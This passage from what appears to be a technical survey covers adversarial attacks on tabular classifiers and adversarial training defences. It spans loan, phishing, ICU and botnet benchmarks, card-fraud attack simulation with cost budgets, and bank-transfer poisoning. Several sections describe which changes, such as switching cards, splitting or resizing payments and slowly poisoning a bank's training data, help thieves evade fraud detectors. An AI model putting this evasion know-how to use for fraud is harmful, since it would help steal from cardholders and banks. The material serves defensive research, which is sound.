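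The phishing features describe a web address, such as its length and how often certain characters appear, and include outside information such as the site's page rank. Half of the 14 rules are inequalities (the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address) and half are conditions (an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash). None is an equation, so CAPGD's repair step has no formula to apply, which probably explains why removing the step made no difference on this dataset. The rules are also looser than the real relationships between features. Adding ten characters to a hostname makes the whole address ten characters longer, but a record in which only the hostname length increases can still pass every check.

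The intensive-care dataset is used to predict from medical measurements whether a patient will survive, and the attack makes patients who died look like survivors. Nobody has an obvious reason to do this, so the dataset tests a model's fragility more than a real threat. The botnet dataset has rules about network traffic, such as a maximum packet size of 1,500 bytes. The malware features describe Windows program files, including the libraries a program imports and how often each byte value occurs.

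Simonetto and colleagues used the five network designs from the CAA tests. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which lets a network weigh features differently for each record. RLN learns how strongly to regularize each weight, STG learns which features to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values. On ordinary data, the five are about as good as XGBoost. On loans, their AUCs range from 0.709 to 0.722, compared with 0.723 for XGBoost. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random good borrower. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the share of defaulters.

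Simonetto and colleagues used plain PGD for adversarial training, as they explain in the CAA paper. The training attack therefore ignored the relationships between features, while the test attack respected them. These results show how well training without propagation defends against an attack that uses it.

### Scores before and after training

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked the benchmark's networks again on three of the datasets. They report a training budget of 0.3 and a test budget of 0.5. Their score is recall, which does not count false alarms (good borrowers, legitimate sites or surviving patients that the network flags by mistake). The last column below adds the false-alarm rate on unattacked data, calculated from the recall and accuracy that Simonetto and colleagues report for the same networks. Each cell gives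 the value before and after adversarial training.

| Dataset and network | Caught, no attack | Caught under CAA | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans: RLN | 68.1 → 70.3% | 0.0 → 63.0% | 37 → 39% |
| Loans: TabTransformer | 70.2 → 74.5% | 5.6 → 69.9% | 38 → 45% |
| Loans: VIME | 67.1 → 65.1% | 2.8 → 10.2% | 36 → 35% |
| Loans: STG | 66.0 → 16.7% | 52.6 → 13.4% | 36 → 6% |
| Loans: TabNet | 67.5 → 0% | 0.3 → 0% | 35 → 0% |
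| Phishing: RLN | 94.4 → 95.2% | 10.6 → 52.3% | 6 → 9% |
| Phishing: TabTransformer | 93.6 → 93.9% | 8.3 → 52.9% | 6 → 8% |
| Phishing: VIME | 92.5 → 93.4% | 47.1 → 67.8% | 7 → 8% |
| Phishing: STG | 93.3 → 94.3% | 56.9 → 89.8% | 9 → 22% |
| Phishing: TabNet | 93.4 → 99.5% | 9.1 → 91.8% | 5 → 59% |
| Intensive care: RLN | 77.5 → 78.0% | 60.9 → 66.6% | 20 → 21% |
| Intensive care: TabTransformer | 75.5 → 77.3% | 46.0 → 65.2% | 18 → 20% |
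| Intensive care: VIME | 72.3 → 72.1% | 50.3 → 52.3% | 17 → 17% |
| Intensive care: STG | 77.6 → 62.6% | 63.6 → 45.1% | 22 → 10% |
| Intensive care: TabNet | 79.7 → 98.4% | 5.5 → 58.5% | 22 → 98% |

RLN on loans is the clearest success. Before adversarial training, CAA could make RLN miss every defaulter. Afterwards, RLN detected 63.0% of them under attack, and false alarms rose by only two points. TabTransformer did better under attack but flagged more good borrowers. On phishing, RLN, TabTransformer and VIME all improved by at least 20 points with few extra false alarms.

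For these three designs, adversarial training lowered AUC on ordinary data by at most 0.007 on any of the three datasets. In the image survey described earlier, robust models were clearly less accurate than ordinary ones. These networks show no sign of a similar loss, but AUC and accuracy are different measures and the budgets are not comparable, so this does not prove that robustness reduces performance less on tabular data.

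Adversarial training hardly improved VIME's robustness on the loan dataset, raising it from 2.8% to 10.2%, though its clean performance stayed the same. Neither team explains this. The smaller training budget cannot be the whole reason, since RLN and TabTransformer trained on the same loans and performed well.

Adversarial training can also reduce the advantage of an attack that respects the relationships between features. Simonetto and colleagues ran an attack that ignores these relationships and counted its infeasible records as failures. On phishing, the ordinary RLN caught 90.1% of addresses under this attack and only 10.8% under CAA. After adversarial training, the two scores were almost the same, at 56.6% and 56.2%. The unconstrained attack had probably been fooling the ordinary model with infeasible records, which stopped working once the model was trained on PGD's examples. On loans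 the gap remained, because the unconstrained attack never produced a feasible record that fooled RLN, before or after training.

### Botnets and malware

The other two datasets left less room for improvement. On malware, before adversarial training, STG caught 93% of malicious programs under CAA and every other network caught at least 94%. Training changed these scores by at most three percentage points.

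This could mean that the malware networks are robust or that CAA is too weak to attack them. The evolutionary search tries about 10,000 altered versions of each program, which is not many for a program with 24,222 features. Even so, attacking 1,000 programs took 16 to 67 minutes depending on the network, compared with 10 to 83 seconds for loans. Simonetto and colleagues recommend the dataset as a challenge for future attacks.

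The botnet results suggest that the standard CAA attack may be too weak to measure robustness reliably. Without adversarial training, RLN still caught 94% of botnet connections under this attack. But when Simonetto and colleagues extended the search from 100 to 200 generations, RLN and VIME both fell below 40%, and at 1,000 generations they fell to zero. TabTransformer and STG remained robust. Under the standard attack, adversarial training raised VIME's detection rate from 40.8% to 94.0%, the only large gain on this dataset.

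### Networks that give everyone the same answer

TabNet's score of 0 on loans means that after adversarial training it never predicts a default, even without an attack. Because four in five borrowers repay, predicting repayment for everyone raised its ordinary accuracy from 65.6% to 79.9%, so a lender who chose a model by accuracy would pick this one.

A network that flags everyone catches every defaulter even under attack, so its recall and robust accuracy are both 100%. TabNet came close to this in intensive care, where it flagged 98% of the patients who survived. Its robust accuracy rose from 5.5% to 58.5%, one of the largest increases in the table, but it became useless for deciding which patients are in danger. On phishing, TabNet has the highest robust accuracy of any network, but it would block 59% of legitimate sites.

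After adversarial training, these networks can still separate the classes better than chance. On botnet traffic, TabNet caught only 0.2% of malicious connections, but its AUC was 0.978, so it still gave nearly all of them higher scores than ordinary traffic. It missed them because almost all the scores were below the threshold for raising an alarm. On loans, TabNet's AUC fell from 0.722 to 0.656, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On intensive care data, STG's AUC barely changed (0.866 before and 0.865 after), though it caught fewer patients and raised fewer false alarms.

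Moving the threshold might therefore restore some of these models' performance on ordinary data. Neither team reports robust accuracy at other thresholds, so whether the models would then resist attacks is unknown. A fairer comparison would set every network's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate, say 10% of legitimate sites, before attacking the networks.

Why the scores shift is also unclear. One plausible cause is that the training attack can change records enough to make defaulters and good borrowers look alike. The network would then limit its training loss by giving everyone nearly the same score, and a small difference in that score would determine whether it flags everyone or nobody. TabNet would be especially prone to this if PGD could easily disguise the records it classifies, as CAA's success against the ordinary TabNet suggests.

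The problem also occurs with images. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD on handwritten digits could end up predicting the same digit for every image. The failure was obvious there because the ten digits are roughly equally common, so accuracy drops to about 10%. It doesn't show in tabular studies because they attack only one class and report recall.

It also distorts comparisons across many models. Simonetto and colleagues report a correlation between clean and robust scores of 0.76 on loans after adversarial training, compared with 0.15 after ordinary training. On botnet traffic the correlation is 1. But a network scores 0 on both measures if it flags nothing and 100 on both if it flags everything. Several of the botnet networks do one or the other, which is enough to produce a near-perfect correlation regardless of how the others score.

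### Adding synthetic records

Simonetto and colleagues also trained the networks on synthetic records, which they generated with six methods. Five use generative networks that learn to imitate the real table: WGAN, TableGAN, CTGAN, TVAE and GOGGLE. The sixth, Cutmix, combines two real records of the same class, taking about half of the new record's features from each. Every training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records, and the attack altered half of each group.

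On the loan dataset, adding synthetic records helped protect two of the networks that adversarial training alone had failed to protect. In Simonetto and colleagues' own run of the CAA attack, VIME caught 10.4% of defaulters after adversarial training alone. Adding Cutmix raised this to 52.9%, while false alarms fell from 35% to 29%, so the gain did not come from flagging more people. With TVAE, VIME caught 66.1%, but false alarms rose to 39%. TVAE also raised STG's detection rate from 12.1% to 67.8%, with false alarms at 39%.

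With CTGAN, STG scored even higher, at 81.2%, but flagged 58% of good borrowers. Djilani and colleagues report 81.5% for adversarially trained STG on loans in their introduction but 13.4% in their table, and the CTGAN result may be the source of this discrepancy.

The benefits were smaller on the other datasets. On phishing, GOGGLE raised RLN's score under attack from 56.2% to 66.1% without adding false alarms, and CTGAN raised TabTransformer's from 56.7% to 66.0%. In intensive care, TVAE raised VIME's score from 52.1% to 61.8%, but false alarms rose from 17% to 21%. Synthetic data could also make a model less robust. On loans, RLN caught 63.0% of defaulters under attack after adversarial training alone, but only 32.0% with GOGGLE's records added.

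Simonetto and colleagues compared methods on 20 combinations of dataset and network, excluding malware, and no method was best on all of them. Adversarial training without synthetic data was best on only four. Cutmix, the simplest method, was best on seven, more than any other. This is surprising because Cutmix can put one borrower's loan and another's instalment in the same record, breaking the arithmetic relationship between them that the test attack has to respect.

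Three of the four wins for training without synthetic data came with TabNet, where recall is a poor measure of performance. On the phishing dataset, TabNet caught 91.8% of phishing addresses under attack when trained without synthetic data and 89.9% when trained with CTGAN data. The network trained with CTGAN data is still much better, because it blocked about 20% of legitimate sites, compared with 59% for the other.

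Small differences in these results may also be due to chance. Simonetto and colleagues average over five random seeds, but the clean scores are identical across seeds, which suggests that they trained each network once and repeated only the attack. Retraining could give a different score, especially for a design as unstable as TabNet.

### A lending study in which attacks improve the score

Simonetto and colleagues trained against PGD and tested with CAA. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues varied both the training and the testing in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a September 2026 study from the University of Twente. Using 396,030 Lending Club loans, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer in six ways each and tested every version on five kinds of data.

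The attacks could change only what an applicant might plausibly misstate, such as income, debt-to-income ratio and credit-card balances. They did not recalculate the debt-to-income ratio when they changed the income, so an altered record could contradict itself. Four attacks appear in the grid:

- FGSM takes one step of 0.1, a tenth of each feature's range, towards the prediction "will repay".
- PGD takes 40 smaller steps and stays within the same budget.
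- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories, without using the model.

For adversarial training, a fifth of the training data consisted of attacked records. Mixed training combined all four attacks. These are the AUC scores for logistic regression:

| Training data | Clean test | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
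|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.870 | 0.861 |
| FGSM | 0.898 | 0.947 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.855 |
| PGD | 0.898 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.855 |
| DeepFool | 0.901 | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.904 | 0.858 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.903 | 0.864 | 0.864 | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| Mixed | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.906 | 0.858 |

Training on FGSM works just as well against PGD, and vice versa. This is inevitable for logistic regression because a linear model's gradient points the same way everywhere, so 40 small steps end up where one large step does. The neural network and the transformer show nearly the same pattern, with scores of 0.952 to 0.959 and 0.976 to 0.980 respectively. Neither kind of training helps against salt-and-pepper noise.

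Niewzwaag and colleagues recommend mixed training when a lender does not know which attack to expect. With mixed training, the transformer scored 0.979 against FGSM and PGD, 0.917 against DeepFool and 0.875 against noise, while its clean score was almost unchanged at 0.903.

However, the scores against FGSM and PGD are implausibly high. The FGSM-trained logistic regression scores 0.898 on clean records and 0.947 on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave a record unchanged, so a competent attack should never improve a model's score.

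### How the attack gives away the label

The likely reason is label leakage, the problem described earlier for FGSM on images. The logistic regression trained on clean data correctly approves 83.9% of the loans that were repaid. The figure is the same on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool tests, so the attacks must have altered only the defaulters' records. If the training data followed the same pattern, a model could learn that a record with the attack's typical shift belongs to a defaulter. Niewzwaag and colleagues say that the trained model learns to recognise the shift, though they present the result as a gain in robustness.

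Suppose the original model treats a high income as a good sign, so the attack raises the stated income of every defaulter by 0.1. In the new training data, many people with high stated incomes are defaulters, and the retrained model may start to treat a high income as a bad sign. The old attack then makes defaulters easier to catch. Someone who knew the new model would state a lower income instead, but the test contains no such records.

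The retrained model catches 71.0% of defaulters on clean records and 86.8% under FGSM, which confirms that the test did not attack this model. In a linear model, an FGSM step towards "will repay" lowers the default score of every record it changes, so an attack aimed at the retrained model could not have raised the share of defaulters caught. The test records almost certainly came from an attack on another model, probably the one trained on clean data. The study therefore shows how well the retrained model recognises an old attack, but shows little about how it would fare against a new one.

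Salt-and-pepper noise is a cleaner test because it altered the records of both good borrowers and defaulters, so the alteration did not reveal who had defaulted. Training on noise improved the score against noise by 0.002 for logistic regression, 0.018 for the neural network and 0.015 for the transformer. Most of the apparent gain against FGSM came from alterations that did reveal defaulters. Noisy records lack that clue, which may explain the weak transfer from FGSM to noise more simply than the difference between the attacks does.

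The gains from DeepFool training are smaller and harder to judge. DeepFool's changes vary in size from record to record, which makes them harder to recognise, and Niewzwaag and colleagues interpret the gains as real robustness. They may be right, but DeepFool also altered only defaulters, and the trained logistic regression again does slightly better on attacked records (0.904) than on clean ones (0.901).

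The clean AUC of 0.904 is far above the 0.72 or so that the benchmark's networks and XGBoost reach on loans from the same lender, so some column in this version of the data may reveal who defaulted. One candidate is the ZIP code, which Niewzwaag and colleagues kept as a feature.

They repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American online lender, where the clean AUC was a more ordinary 0.70 to 0.71. The neural network trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.705 on clean records and 0.811 on attacked ones. The method was the same, so the second experiment reproduced the leak as well as the result. The effect was weaker for the other two models, whose AUCs under attack were at most 0.039 above their clean ones.

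Training against PGD instead of FGSM largely solved the problem on images, but it does not help in the lending study, because any change to a record identifies a defaulter, regardless of how the attack chose it. The remedy is to alter records from both classes during training and to run a fresh attack on the finished model. Djilani and colleagues attacked each finished network directly, and none scored higher under attack than on clean records.

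## Card fraud: carrying a change through computed features

Many of the most useful features in card fraud depend on other records, whereas the instalment on a loan depends only on other columns of the same record. A payment of 400 means little by itself, but it looks suspicious if the same card has made six such payments in the past hour. Fraud systems therefore summarise a card's history in features such as its number of payments in the last 24 hours. A thief who spends less or waits until the next day also changes these features.

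Melo and colleagues, at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Lisbon, built this into adversarial training. Their simulated thief changes the raw features of a payment. Their software then works out the effect on the roughly 250 engineered features before the model scores the altered record.

### Why the attack starts from the raw payment

*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes a mismatch between the bank transfers a thief can submit online and the features a fraud model receives. A thief who has taken over an account submits a raw transfer, with an amount, a time and a recipient. The bank computes features from that transfer and the customer's past ones, and gives them to the model. A standard attack alters these features directly, so the thief would have to find a raw transfer that produces the altered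 values, and often none exists. For example, an attack might give four transfers a total of 1,000 and an average of 180, but four transfers that total 1,000 must average 250.

An attacker may also be unable to produce a record even if its features are consistent. Melo and colleagues give the example of an attack that raises a card's 24-hour payment count from 5 to 12. This would require moving seven other payments into the window, which would also change the counts for other groups they belong to, such as payments at a particular shop. A thief cannot move past payments, and could raise the count by making seven new ones, but the fraud system would score each of those too.

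Computing engineered features from raw ones avoids the search, because a given payment and history produce only one set of engineered features. Some of these come from a single row, such as a country read from a phone number. Others, which Feedzai calls profiles, aggregate many rows, usually by card or merchant over a time window. A third group combines profiles with the current payment, such as a z-score that measures how many standard deviations the amount lies from the card's average over the past week.

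Earlier fraud attacks left computed fields unchanged. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, marked some fields of a transaction as non-editable, and the strictest FraudBench protocol froze the fields that a payment company computes internally. Freezing is right for a field that the thief cannot influence at all, but a thief can indirectly lower a 24-hour total by spending less, so it is wrong to freeze that total.

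### Exact updates

Melo and colleagues apply a change to one fraudulent payment in four steps:

1. Change the categories and numbers that need no history, such as the location, either singly or in groups.
2. Shift the time of the payment and update the profiles.
3. Change the amount and update the profiles again.
4. If the thief uses a new card, reset the profiles that depend on the card.

A change to a payment's amount is easy to propagate to other features. Suppose payments on a card total 1,200 over the past hour, including the current payment of 100. If the attack lowers that payment to 50, the total becomes 1,150, and the software needs only the old total and the difference to compute it. The software can then update the features that depend on the total. With six payments in the hour, the average falls from 200 to about 192, and the ratio of the current payment to the average falls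 from 0.50 to 0.26.

Subtraction works for sums and averages, but it would fail for a maximum. If the altered payment was the largest of the week, the new maximum might be the second-largest payment, which cannot be calculated from the old maximum.

Some raw features have to change together. Changing latitude and longitude separately can place a shopper in the sea, so the attack draws both from regions where the data contains enough payments. When the thief switches cards, the attack copies all the card features from another card chosen at random. This keeps combinations realistic because the results of security-code checks, for example, may be distributed differently for different card issuers.

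A new card also gets a new history, so its count of payments goes back to 1 and the other card profiles return to their starting values. This suits a virtual card that a thief has just created with stolen banking details, but it fits an ordinary stolen card less well because the bank's profiles already contain the owner's purchases.

### Estimating the effect of a different time

Changing the time is harder because the 24-hour window moves with the payment. If a thief waits three hours, some earlier payments drop out of the window and the owner may have made new ones. The training loop tries many changes to many payments, so Melo and colleagues estimate the new profiles instead of recounting everything each time.

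For busy groups, the software uses a look-up table that stores the average value of each profile for every hour. A large electronics website may have tens of thousands of payments in a month, so adding or removing one barely changes its monthly count. When the attack moves a payment from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m., the software reads the 9 p.m. value from the table.

This would not work for a single card, where one payment can double the count. For these sparse histories Melo and colleagues train regression models, as follows:

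1. Take a real payment and shift it by a random delay, forwards or backwards, of between one minute and one week.
2. Recalculate its profiles exactly.
3. Train a model to predict the exact profiles from the payment's original features and the delay.
4. During adversarial training, use the model's prediction in place of the exact calculation.

They draw the delays evenly on a logarithmic scale. A week is about 10,000 minutes, so roughly a quarter of the delays fall between one and ten minutes, another quarter between ten and 100 minutes, and so on. The models therefore train on many short delays, which matter for one-hour windows.

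The regression models receive summaries of a card's history, not the times of its individual payments. If a card has made five payments in 24 hours, the count after a three-hour delay depends on when those five took place. Counts over shorter windows narrow the possibilities but cannot determine the new count exactly. The estimates may also conflict. For example, the predicted count may be 4.3 when the predicted total and average imply 6. The approximation then produces the kind of impossible record that propagation is meant to prevent.

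Some profiles were hard to predict. Melo and colleagues compared the estimates with exact values and discarded the profiles with large errors and a low $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains. Removing them did not noticeably reduce the fraud model's performance on ordinary data, but this test did not measure the profiles' value under attack. A profile that is hard to predict after a delay may also be hard for a thief to control, which would make it useful to a defender.

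An exact method may be practical when a customer has few past transactions. Carminati and colleagues noticed that counts and totals change only when a transaction enters or leaves a window. Their simulated attack therefore tries only the moments just after each past transfer and just after that transfer drops out of each of four windows: an hour, a day, a week and a month. The active customers in their data made about 18 transfers a month, so the attack computes exact profiles for at most 90 moments instead of every possible time in the month.

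### What each change costs the thief

Melo and colleagues assign a cost to each change to a raw feature and limit the total cost, rather than how far each feature may move. Changes to engineered features add nothing to the total, whereas CAPGD's budget also counts computed columns. Because only raw changes count, the software can check the budget before the slower step of updating the profiles.

They set the costs after interviewing fraud experts:

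| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network, such as a new IP address through a VPN | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount, from 2% to five times the original | up to 26 |
| Card reset: a new card number with the same other card details | 33 |
| Card switch: a new card with different details | 49 |

The 33 for the reset is already part of a card switch, so making every change at its maximum adds up to 100. A budget of 30 rules out a card switch but allows almost everything else.

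The cost of changing the amount depends on the factor $s$ by which the thief multiplies it:

$$\text{cost}(s) = \begin{cases} c\,\log(s) & s > 1\\ c\,\log(1/s) & s \le 1\end{cases}$$

If the maximum cost of 26 applies to cutting a payment to 2% of its original amount, then halving or doubling a payment has a cost of 4.6, and multiplying it by five has a cost of 10.7. Melo and colleagues wanted the cost of reductions to rise quickly, since a thief who spends less also steals less. It does rise quickly relative to the money involved, because reducing a payment of 100 by 80 has the same cost as increasing it by 400.

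For a time shift $\delta t$ the cost is $c'\log(|\delta t|+1)$, with $\delta t$ in milliseconds. Because the unit is so small, even short delays have a high cost. With a maximum of 18 for a week, a delay of one minute has a cost of 9.8, an hour 13.4 and a day 16.3. The cost of waiting one minute is therefore more than half that of waiting a week, and slightly more than that of quadrupling the payment. Measuring in minutes would have given short delays a much lower cost. Melo and colleagues call their costs illustrative, and changing them would alter which attacks the model trains against.

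### Searching for the best attack

The fraud model consists of boosted decision trees, which rules out PGD. Melo and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who can read the model's score for any altered payment. They compare several search methods.

Random search generates many altered versions of each payment, 500 in the test, and succeeds if any of them passes as legitimate. Each version changes only a few features, which keeps most attacks cheap. The success rate rose from about 20% with a small budget to about 80% with a large one. It jumped at budgets of 33 and 49, the prices of a card reset and a card switch, so getting rid of the card's history is evidently one of the most effective things a thief can do.

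Stochastic coordinate descent picks a feature at random, tries a grid of values that fit the budget, keeps the best one, and moves on to another feature until a full round brings no improvement. In one version, the best value is the one that gives the lowest fraud score. In another, it is the one that lowers the score most per unit of budget used. Both versions did worse than random search except at the largest budget.

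The budget may explain this. Suppose it is 65, and the search changes the network, the location and the amount before it gets to the card. Those changes can use up to 33, leaving only 32, and a card reset needs 33. The search cannot undo the earlier changes without raising the score, so it is stuck. At the largest budget in this comparison, 82, every change fits and the order matters less.

Greedy search tries every value of every feature before each move, then makes the best change, so it can change the card immediately. It needs many more model evaluations, but it beat random search at nearly every budget, and Melo and colleagues chose it for training.

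This comparison left out changes of time. Including them made random search take four times as long, even with the estimated profiles.

### The training loop for boosted trees

Adversarial training of a neural network adjusts the weights the network already has. Boosting works by adding trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Melo and colleagues use LightGBM, a standard program for this, and keep its ordinary way of growing a tree, whereas the spam-detection methods in the next section change how a tree chooses its splits. Their loop runs as follows:

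1. Compute the engineered features for all payments and train the profile estimators.
2. Train a fraud model on unaltered data.
3. Choose a fraction of the frauds in the training data, and search for the best attack on each within the budget. Attack every fraud in the validation data as well.
4. Propagate each change, then put the altered record in place of the original, still labelled as fraud.
5. Add trees to the model until its validation score stops improving.
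6. Attack the validation frauds again, this time using the updated model, and measure the attack's success rate and the model's score with and without attacks.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the score under attack settles.

They tried attacking different shares of the training frauds. A larger share made the model improve faster at first, but the final robustness was about the same and performance on clean data was lower. They settled on 5%. They also compared launching new attacks after a fixed number of trees with waiting until the model had converged, and chose to wait.

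Attacking only 5% of the training frauds in each round keeps the work manageable. The data contains roughly 400,000 frauds over 20 weeks. If they are spread evenly, the training period has about 200,000, of which each round attacks about 10,000, and the validation period adds about 80,000.

### Results on 34 million payments

The data came from a payment-processing network. Melo and colleagues took every card with at least one fraud and 5% of the other cards, about 180 million payments in all. This sampling keeps each card's history complete but makes fraud look more common than it is. After computing the features, they kept only the payments made without the physical card, mostly online. This left about 34 million payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. They used the first ten weeks for training, the next four for validation and the last six for testing.

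A fraud team can investigate only a limited number of alerts, so the score counts only thresholds at which the model flags at most 1% of legitimate payments. The score is a partial AUC, the area under this part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that a perfect model gets 1. It equals the average share of frauds caught over these thresholds. The ordinary model scored 0.42 and caught 58% of frauds at the 1% limit. Random guessing would score 0.005.

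Moderate attacks cut the ordinary model's score by about 30%, which would take it from 0.42 to about 0.29. Under the most aggressive attacks, the model did no better than guessing. Adversarial training prevented most of this damage, but Melo and colleagues publish the robust scores only as plotted curves, so exact values are hard to give.

A bigger training budget did not always help. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, probably because both budgets allow the thief to change cards. The model trained with a budget of 30 had no changed cards in its training examples, and it did better than the others against small attacks. A bank that has another way to stop thieves from changing cards would be better off with that model.

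The robust models performed 4% to 7% worse on unattacked payments, and those trained against the strongest attacks lost the most. These are relative losses, so a score of 0.42 would fall to between 0.39 and 0.40. On the validation data, the chosen settings had lost only about 1%. The validation score was probably too high, because Melo and colleagues had used the same four weeks of data to decide when to stop adding trees and which settings to keep.

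The loss may also be larger for new cards. Many of the training attacks turn a fraud on a card with a long history into a fraud on a card with none. A model trained on these records could give every new card a higher fraud score, including those of genuine customers, and an average over all payments would hide this.

### Testing with the simulator used for training

Melo and colleagues generated new attacks against each trained model, which avoids the main fault of the credit-scoring study in which attacks improved the score. Their search can also leave a payment unchanged, so an attack never makes a fraud easier to catch. But the test and training attacks use the same kind of search, with the same costs and estimated profiles. A stronger search might find weaknesses, and Melo and colleagues suggest comparing their method with white-box training.

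The estimated profiles create a more specific risk of label leakage. Only frauds go through the estimators during training, so the model could learn to recognise them by a pattern in the estimates, such as counts that are not whole numbers. Changing the time would then raise the score, so the search would avoid it. The model would appear robust to delays, but a real thief who waited would produce whole-number counts and might escape detection. The experiments without changes of time do not have this problem, because all their updates are exact, so their results are more trustworthy.

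Melo and colleagues also compare adversarial training only with ordinary training, not with adversarial training that changes the engineered features directly or leaves them unchanged. Their results therefore support training against realistic attacks on cards, amounts and locations, but do not show how much of the benefit comes from propagation. The data is private, so outside researchers cannot run the missing comparisons on it, and it covers a single payment network.

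Another gap is that the method alters one fraudulent payment at a time and keeps the card's other payments fixed. Suppose a thief makes five payments of 400 within an hour, for a total of 2,000. If the attack halves only the fifth payment, the hourly total is still 1,800. A thief who had learned to make smaller payments would halve all five, and the total would be 1,000, which looks much more normal. Attacking payments one at a time therefore understates what a patient thief can do. But a thief who still wanted to steal 2,000 would need ten payments of 200, and the higher count might raise an alarm.

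### Recomputing a customer's whole history

*Fraud Detection Under Siege*, a study of bank transfers by Paladini, Monti and colleagues also published in August 2023, does carry altered transactions into later ones. It uses about a million transfers from an Italian bank. The simulated thief has malware on a customer's device, observes the customer's habits, and makes transfers of a typical size at typical times, testing each one first on an imitation of the bank's model. Transfers that get past the bank enter its training data as legitimate, so the next version of the model is more tolerant, and the thief gradually takes larger amounts. This is a poisoning attack, which corrupts the data a model learns from.

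To compute features, the bank groups a customer's transfers by each of five attributes, such as the recipient's account or the IP address. For each group, it calculates a count, a sum, an average and a standard deviation over five time windows, from an hour to 30 days. This gives 100 features, and others bring the total to 174 before feature selection.

Melo and colleagues start from a fraud and make it look legitimate. Paladini and colleagues start from a legitimate transfer and turn it into a fraud:

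1. Train the bank's model in the usual way.
2. Pick real transfers at random. Keep the amount and time, which a careful thief would imitate, and replace what a thief could not keep the same, such as the recipient's account and the connection.
3. Recompute the aggregates exactly from the customer's entire history.
4. Keep the altered transfers that the model accepts as legitimate, label them as fraud, put them in place of the originals, and train the model again.

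In one example, a €3,100 transfer to an Italian account becomes a transfer to a Spanish account, made from a different connection but for the same amount and at the same second. The customer's total spending stays the same, but the features for the recipient change because the customer has never paid the Spanish account before.

To simulate a second fraud against the same customer, the software adds the first altered transfer to the customer's history before it recomputes the aggregates. The bank normally leaves known frauds out of a customer's profile, so the software temporarily labels the first one as legitimate. This matches a real attack in which the bank has not noticed the first theft and treats it as part of the customer's normal behaviour.

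Paladini and colleagues also trained a neural network with FGSM, which adds its changes directly to the aggregated features. The table shows the average amount stolen from 30 customers over two months, for attackers with different knowledge of the bank's system.

| Attacker's knowledge | No defence | FGSM training | Altered raw transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €266,800 | €302,000 | €113,900 |
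| Features and update schedule | €276,300 | €265,700 | €97,200 |
| Everything | €501,600 | €472,600 | €326,500 |

FGSM training made little difference, while training on altered raw transfers reduced the losses by 35% to 65%. This comes closest to the comparison missing from the Feedzai study, and it supports starting from raw transactions. However, it does not isolate the effect of propagation, because the altered transfers also reflect knowledge of how this thief behaves, and training on the aggregated features against a stronger attack than FGSM might have worked better.

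The defence helped boosted trees more than the neural network. With XGBoost, the average amount stolen by an attacker with no knowledge of the system fell from about €187,000 to €1,330. An attacker with full knowledge of it still stole about €102,000, 76% less than before, and the bank detected none of those attacks. This attacker can test every transfer on an exact copy of the model and send only the ones that pass, so the defence can reduce the amount stolen but is unlikely to detect the attacks.

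Adversarial training also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. Even without it, the systems flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, far above the 1% limit in the Feedzai study. Carminati and colleagues estimate that a bank has the staff to inspect about 1% of its transfers.

The defence was also better at stopping a first theft than later ones. Once a fraud had entered the customer's history, the model often accepted the next. Nearly all the frauds in the data were synthetic, and Paladini and colleagues did not test the defence against an attack redesigned to defeat it.

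### Later payments and hidden histories

Later transactions can also help the defender, because a fraudulent purchase that looks normal at first may stand out once the owner's usual purchases surround it. In *FRAUDability*, Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied a detector that examines a customer's purchases in sequences of ten. A fraud inserted into the history appears in up to ten overlapping sequences, first as the newest purchase and eventually as the oldest. They count an attack as undetected only if the detector accepts all of those sequences.

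Even under this stricter test, 92% to 98% of the frauds from the gradient-based attack went undetected on data from a real shopping platform. The attack set both the purchase details and the purchase's place in the sequence. Late detection has limited value if the goods have already shipped, although it can still protect the customer from the next theft.

All these attacks assume that the thief knows a good deal about the history. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) argues that most card thieves do not. They may know roughly how a bank builds its features, but they would need a stolen card's past payments to calculate the values for it. Some banks also aggregate by payment terminal, and a thief would then need the terminal's history too.

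Lunghi and colleagues divide the features of a payment into those the thief controls, those the thief knows, and those the thief cannot see. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, which improves a strategy by trial and error. For each payment, a program reads the known features, sets the features it controls, such as the amount, and submits the payment. It receives a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if the bank blocks it, then adjusts its strategy. It has no access to any card's aggregates, so it searches for choices that work across many histories.

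Every attempt is a real payment after which the thief may lose the card, so the program has to balance trying new patterns against using ones that already work. The attacker in the Feedzai study has a much easier task, because it can freely check the exact fraud score of hundreds of versions of a payment before choosing one. Training against this attacker is a cautious choice for each separate payment. But the attacker starts again with every fraud, whereas a thief who learns from one card to the next can adapt to the defended model over weeks.

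## Spam detection: robust training for decision trees

Melo and colleagues trained their card-fraud model on altered records but grew the trees in the usual way. Other researchers change how the trees grow, and their most detailed security test is on a detector of spam links on Twitter.

A decision tree sorts records through a series of splits, each of which compares one feature with a threshold. For example, a split might test whether at least 55% of an account's posts contain a link. The record ends up in a leaf, which holds a score. A small change to a feature affects the score only if the feature's value crosses a threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

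### Finding the smallest successful change

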